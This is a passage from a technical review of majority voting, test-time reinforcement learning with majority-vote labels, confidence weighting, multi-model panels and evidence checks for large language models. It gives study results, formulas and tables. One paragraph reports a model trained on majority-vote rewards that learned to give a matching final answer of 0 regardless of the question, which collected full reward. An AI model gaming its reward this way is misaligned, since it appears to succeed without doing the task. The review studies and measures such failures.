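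These causes can combine. A common misconception may enter many reasoning chains at the same point, and post-training may then make that line of reasoning more likely.

### Training on majority answers

In test-time reinforcement learning, majority answers serve as training labels, so an error that wins the vote can become more frequent. *TTRL* (2025) introduced the method to train models on questions without known answers:

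1. Sample many responses to a question.
2. Treat the majority answer as correct.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every response with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Adjust the model to make the rewarded responses more probable, and repeat.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a similar loop and predicts that it will work as long as majority answers remain more accurate than single answers.

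In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on four mathematics tests. Average accuracy rose from 17.3% to 24.1% for Llama 3.2 3B, from 36.3% to 42.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 19.3% to 57.6% for Qwen3-4B.

But the method can also turn a narrow lead into near-certainty. Suppose a single sample has a 35% chance of giving one particular wrong answer and a 30% chance of giving the right one, with the rest spread over many other answers. If each round of training doubles the weight of the most common answer and then rescales the probabilities, after five rounds the wrong answer has a probability of about 95% and the right one has fallen to 2.5%. If the right answer had started with the same five-point lead, it would have reached about 95% instead.

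*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) derives this sharpening effect for majority votes and other rewards based only on a model's own outputs. Training on these rewards works when the model's initial confidence matches correctness and fails badly when it doesn't. In the paper's experiments, performance rose and then fell with every such reward tested, and when it fell depended mainly on the starting model.

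Average accuracy can hide worse performance on individual questions. Lin and colleagues tracked each question during training across three models and two tests. The models could already solve 44.5% of questions and remained able to, got worse on 21.6%, and went from unable to able to solve only 0.7%. Llama 3.2 3B declined on the most questions, getting worse on 53.8% of MATH500 even though its accuracy on the test rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. It must have become only somewhat worse on many of these questions, since it couldn't otherwise have scored 52.1%. The 0.7% also understates the benefit of training, because it leaves out questions that the models already solved sometimes and learned to solve reliably.

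On the questions that Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer initially won the vote about 58% of the time, but almost never did by the last third of training. Lin and colleagues found that the majority answer changed often at first, and that accuracy fell only after it settled. Their modified method uses this pattern as a warning sign. It gives weaker rewards while the majority is unstable, gives a small reward to popular minority answers, and skips some updates once a disputed answer has settled. It raised Llama's average accuracy from 24.1% to 29.2% and cut the share of questions that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

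In the worst case, the model learns to produce matching answers without answering the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model trained on science problems with majority-vote rewards. When asked how much sugar to dissolve in water, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams but then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel. All the samples received the full reward because their answers matched.

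Wrong majority labels do less harm when errors are scattered than when they are concentrated. Suppose 10 of 64 responses give the winning wrong answer, 5 give the right one, and the other 49 are scattered over other wrong answers. The label is wrong, but those 49 responses still correctly get no reward. If 60 responses share the wrong answer and 4 are right, all 64 rewards are wrong.

He and colleagues found that training on a small set of questions avoided collapse and could improve reasoning even when the majority answers were wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) also argues that majority-vote rewards can sometimes replace verified ones, but says the conditions for success are unsettled. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the majority answer is wrong on a much larger share of questions in harder tests.

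Drawing more samples for each label corrects only some of the errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of wrong labels for questions with two possible answers. Let *B* be 1 if the model's more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *V* be the chance that the sampled majority differs from that answer. The chance of a wrong label is then

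$$U = B + (1-2B)\,V$$

If the more probable answer is right, *U* equals *V*, which falls toward zero as the number of samples grows. If that answer is wrong, *U* equals 1 − *V*, so more samples make a wrong label more likely.

Wang and colleagues also developed a training method that makes more cautious updates when the vote is close. The method matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. But it uses the vote share to judge how reliable a label is, so it is least cautious when nearly all the samples agree, even if their answer is wrong.

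## Can weighted votes, other models or outside checks correct a wrong consensus?

A plain vote gives careful and careless reasoning equal weight. Giving more weight to better samples could let a correct minority answer win. But if the answer in all ten samples is Sydney, Sydney wins under any weighting. Correcting an error that every sample repeats requires a different model or outside information.

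### Weighting votes by confidence

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, describe a method called confidence-informed self-consistency. After each sample, the program asks the model to rate its own answer as 1 (right) or 0 (wrong) and records the probability the model gives to "1". That probability is the sample's confidence, *c*ᵢ, and it determines the weight of the sample's vote:

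$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

The answer with the largest total weight wins. The setting *T*, which is separate from the sampling temperature, controls how much confidence matters. Suppose three samples give Sydney with confidence 0.5 and two give Canberra with confidence 0.9. Sydney wins with 55% of the weight when *T* = 2, but Canberra wins with 60% when *T* = 0.5. A very high *T* gives an ordinary vote, and a very low one returns the most confident sample's answer.

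Weighting the votes mainly saved computation. Across nine instruction-tuned models and about 17,000 questions, ten weighted votes were as accurate as 18.6 unweighted ones on average. With ten samples each, weighting raised accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms, which would take a score of 70% to 70.8%.

A well-calibrated confidence score can still be useless for weighting votes. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions right and 5% of hard ones. Scoring every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, but all the samples for a question get the same weight, so the vote doesn't change. Weighting needs a score that separates right from wrong answers to the *same* question. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared pairs of such answers and found that, with their best method, the right one had the higher confidence 62.3% of the time. Having the model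 state its confidence as 1 or 0 gave the lowest calibration error of the four methods tested, but the right answer scored higher only 52.2% of the time, and weighting by these scores saved the fewest samples.

In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate confidence from the model's token probabilities instead. At each step, they average the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and reverse the sign. The score is high when the model strongly favors one token, because the other candidates have very low probabilities. Their program averages these scores over the whole response or only its last 2,048 tokens, where a mistake may matter most. It can then weight the votes by confidence, or first keep only the most confident 10% of responses.

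The results below use 512 samples per question. The weighted vote uses the whole-response average, and the last column uses the end of each response.

| Accuracy (%) | One sample | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Weighted vote, top 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
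| Qwen3-32B, GPQA Diamond | 68.9 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 72.5 |

Weighting alone added at most 0.4 points in any of the 14 combinations of model and test. Discarding the less confident responses changed accuracy much more, but sometimes lowered it. HMMT 2025 has only 30 problems, so DeepSeek-8B's gain of 14 points amounts to about four problems and GPT-OSS-120B's loss to about one. Fu and colleagues averaged 64 repetitions, which reduces the effect of luck in sampling but not in the choice of problems. The more dependable benefit may be less computation, since stopping unconfident responses early cut the number of tokens by up to 84.7%.

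### Why 280 comparisons found no clear benefit

Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five benchmarks, counting Qwen3 with reasoning on and off as separate models. Six methods each used one signal, such as token entropy, response length or the number of hedging words, and the seventh combined all six. After a correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark significantly beat a plain vote among eight samples. Without the correction, about 14 combinations could pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if no method helped, and only five did.

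The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. That implies an overall gain of roughly 0.2 points, which is far too small to detect on tests of 83 to 500 questions. One of the six signals was agreement, and weighting votes by agreement can't change the winner. The study is therefore good evidence that weighting rarely matters, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit.

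The difference from Taubenfeld and colleagues' results is partly statistical. They averaged over many models and thousands of questions, so they could detect a gain of 1%, whereas Althoubi tested each combination separately. The models probably matter too, since Taubenfeld and colleagues used older models without long reasoning, while half of Althoubi's models reasoned before answering. For Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer tokens was evidence for an answer with reasoning off but evidence against it with reasoning on, so a weight that helps one model could hurt another.

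The number of samples can't explain that contrast, since Taubenfeld and colleagues used five or ten and Althoubi used eight. It does matter for the comparison with Fu and colleagues, because keeping the best 10% of 512 responses leaves about 51 votes, while 10% of eight is less than one. Althoubi did not test filtering. Fu and colleagues, like Althoubi, found that weighting alone barely changed accuracy.

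### Why a second model can help

A second model helps most when it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims as true and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim only 0.5% of the time. If the first model also makes every error that the second one makes, both accept 5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for the rate at which both accept a false claim:

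$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the error correlation. With the error rates above, the result is 2.9% at a correlation of 0.36, the average Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs from the same model family, and 2.2% at 0.26, their average for pairs from different families. They measured these correlations using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, on 15 open models.

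In their data, however, choosing a model from another family barely changed the rate of shared errors. With one type of probe, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixed pairs did slightly worse. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The models' accuracy can easily matter more than their family, because an inaccurate partner adds errors even if they are less correlated with the other model's.

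In this yes-or-no setting, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. On an open question, they can give different wrong answers, so a right answer can still win.

### Panels of different models

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested this on several kinds of question. Qwen3-235B answered each question 12 times. A panel of four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then each answered the question once, without seeing those 12 answers. The program returned whichever of the 12 answers had the most support from the panel.

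| Accuracy (%) | Majority of the 12 candidates | Chosen by the panel | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 65.4 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| MATH500 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |

The panel did better on every test, though the gain on GPQA could be due to chance. Qwen3-235B's score on AIME 2024 is surprisingly low, since single samples from the smaller Qwen3-32B scored 80.6% on the same test in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Qwen3-235B was therefore probably not reasoning at length in Liu's experiments, and the gains may be smaller for models that do.

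The other panel members may also have been better at the task. Removing Qwen3-235B from the panel raised the accuracy of its majority answer on AIME 2024 from 70% to 77%. Liu therefore made a fairer comparison, between panels of two to four different models and the same number of samples from one model, averaged over all four models. The mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate on AIME 2024. Mixing models did not always help on AIME 2025 and GPQA, where the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points.

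Agreement among one model's samples nevertheless predicted which answers were right better than agreement among different models did, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 higher on AIME 2024. Liu describes this as better calibration, but AUROC measures only how well agreement ranks right answers above wrong ones.

Liu also found that errors across questions had an average correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 between models from different families. In all three cases, some of the correlation comes from questions that are hard for every model.

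Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, report higher error correlations. They collected 174,384 yes-or-no votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. Repeated samples from one model had a median error correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and open models from different families averaged about 0.6. Li and Hai estimate the correlation between hidden scores that they assume underlie the votes. This usually gives a larger number than correlating the errors directly, as Liu did. Still, taking the majority of three samples from one model reduced their measure of loss by only 0.001.

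They also calculate how many errors would remain if a committee could grow without limit. If every member is right with probability *p*, and every pair has the same hidden-score correlation ρ, the majority's error rate approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For members that are right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.6 leaves an error rate of about 14%, and a correlation of 0.84 leaves about 18%. Condorcet's theorem, which assumes independent votes, would predict zero.

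Changing the number of votes needed for acceptance can still help when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If accepting a bad program is much worse than rejecting a good one, a committee might require four votes out of five instead of three. In Li and Hai's study, choosing the threshold this way cut average loss by 15.7% compared with majority voting. About four-fifths of that reduction came from taking account of how bad each mistake is and how accurate the members are, and the rest came from modelling the correlations.

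Models' forecasting errors are also strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about events. This figure overstates how much the models share misconceptions, because some outcomes are unpredictable. If all three gave every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors would be perfectly correlated.

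### Do different models give the same wrong answers?

Tan and colleagues found little overlap (9.6%) between two models' self-consistent errors, which seems to conflict with results from a test of Colombian law. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%.

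Part of the gap comes from what the two studies count. Suppose one model is consistently wrong on 100 questions. A second model gets 60 of them right and gives the same wrong answer as the first on 35 of the other 40. Manrique and colleagues count only the questions that both models got wrong, so their measure would be 88% (35 of 40). Tan and colleagues count all the first model's errors, which would give 35%. They also require the second model to repeat the error consistently, which lowers the figure further.

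The question format also affects how often models agree on a wrong answer. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, so two models that each picked one of them at random would match a third of the time. Tan and colleagues used questions with free-text answers, which can be wrong in many more ways. Of the ten hardest legal questions, two depended on a document that the models had not received, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Models may well choose the same option when a question is flawed, but there were too few such questions to explain most of the overlap.

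In Manrique and colleagues' test of 15 models, which averaged 74.6%, the majority vote beat 11 models but lost to the top four because weaker models had equal votes. Their conclusion that majority voting does not help is therefore too strong. Liu likewise notes that a panel does not beat its strongest member when the members are very unequal. A vote is useful when nobody knows which model is best, but testing the models on a small set of questions with known answers could identify it.

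At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. With four options, 15 models guessing independently would include a right answer 98.7% of the time, so this result doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the models collectively know the answers.

Even a varied panel of models can agree on a wrong answer. Liu's four models all gave the same wrong answer on 3% of GPQA questions and 14% of MMLU-Pro questions. In one chemistry question, all four gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. Unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH500, but only 77% of the time on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro.

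### Using a verifier or a second model's internal states

A trained verifier is a model that learns from examples of good and bad solutions to score new ones. It can give the highest score to an answer that few samples give, but it may not work on unfamiliar subjects. Liu gave four verifiers, most of them specialists in mathematics, the same 12 candidate solutions per question. The best one scored 95.6% on MATH500, slightly above the majority vote's 95.2%. On GPQA, the four scored between 26.8% and 32.3%, all below the vote's 33.3%.

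Tan and colleagues use a second model to detect self-consistent errors. Their *cross-model probe* works in four steps:

1. Give the question and the first model's answer to a second model.
2. Train a classifier on the second model's internal states to predict whether the answer is wrong.
3. Train another classifier on the first model's internal states.
4. Combine the two scores, choosing the weight of each on separate questions with known answers.

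For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. The AUROC rose for all eight combinations of model and dataset, by 0.01 to 0.08. When Tan and colleagues trained the classifiers on one dataset and tested them on the other, the gains were 0.05 to 0.10, though the resulting AUROCs were mostly lower, at 0.79 to 0.88.

The benefit may come largely from having a more capable model read the answer. When Qwen2.5-72B checked Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination gave the smaller model's classifier no weight. Gorbett and colleagues similarly found that a classifier reading both models' internal states was no better at detecting false claims the two models had both accepted than one reading a single model's. Their detectors also transferred poorly. AUROC fell from as high as 0.82 on familiar datasets to 0.64–0.66 on new ones.

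These probes need access to internal states, and they need answers that people have already marked right or wrong. They can flag a suspicious answer but don't supply the right one.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require known answers. Two models each judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose they both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The check proves six shared errors but misses the other four, where at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. It therefore misses any misconception that both models apply consistently.

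### Checking agreed answers against evidence

A reference document can supply evidence that the votes lack, but finding one for every answer can take a lot of resources. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested when to look for one. Three small models from different families judged, without evidence, whether short claims were true. Zhou and Lin had made half the claims false by changing a number. The majority vote accepted 42.7% of these false claims, and all three models accepted the same false claim about three times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

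A common approach checks evidence only when the judges disagree. JuryProbe instead uses claims with known labels to test whether the judges tend to make the same errors. If they do, it sends every claim the majority accepts back to the same judges with a trusted reference. If they don't, it keeps the majority's decision. The table compares the options on sets of 300 claims.

| Rule | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Extra judge calls |
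|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without evidence | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Check when the judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| Check every claim the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Check every claim | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking only disagreements misses the false claims that all three judges accept. JuryProbe found a high risk of shared errors in all ten random splits of the data, so its results are identical to those in the third row. The improvement comes from the references, and the risk test only determines whether to use them. JuryProbe also never rechecks claims that the majority rejected, so it still loses 42% of the true claims. If references are easy to get, checking every claim gives better results.

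Larger judges still accepted false claims. A panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, judging scientific claims without evidence, accepted 23% of the false ones. Checking the accepted claims against full abstracts reduced this to 1%.

These results rely on references known to be relevant. Zhou and Lin also tried a simple keyword search, which found relevant evidence for only 44% of the false scientific claims. Poor evidence mostly made the small judges reject claims, whether true or false. With three retrieved sentences per claim, they accepted 2.1% of the false claims, down from 21.1%, and 32.6% of the true ones, down from 59.5%.

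A reference can also distract judges from an error that is visible in the claim itself. The judges accepted 1.3% of false claims that contradicted themselves when they had no reference, but 13.8% when they checked every claim against one.
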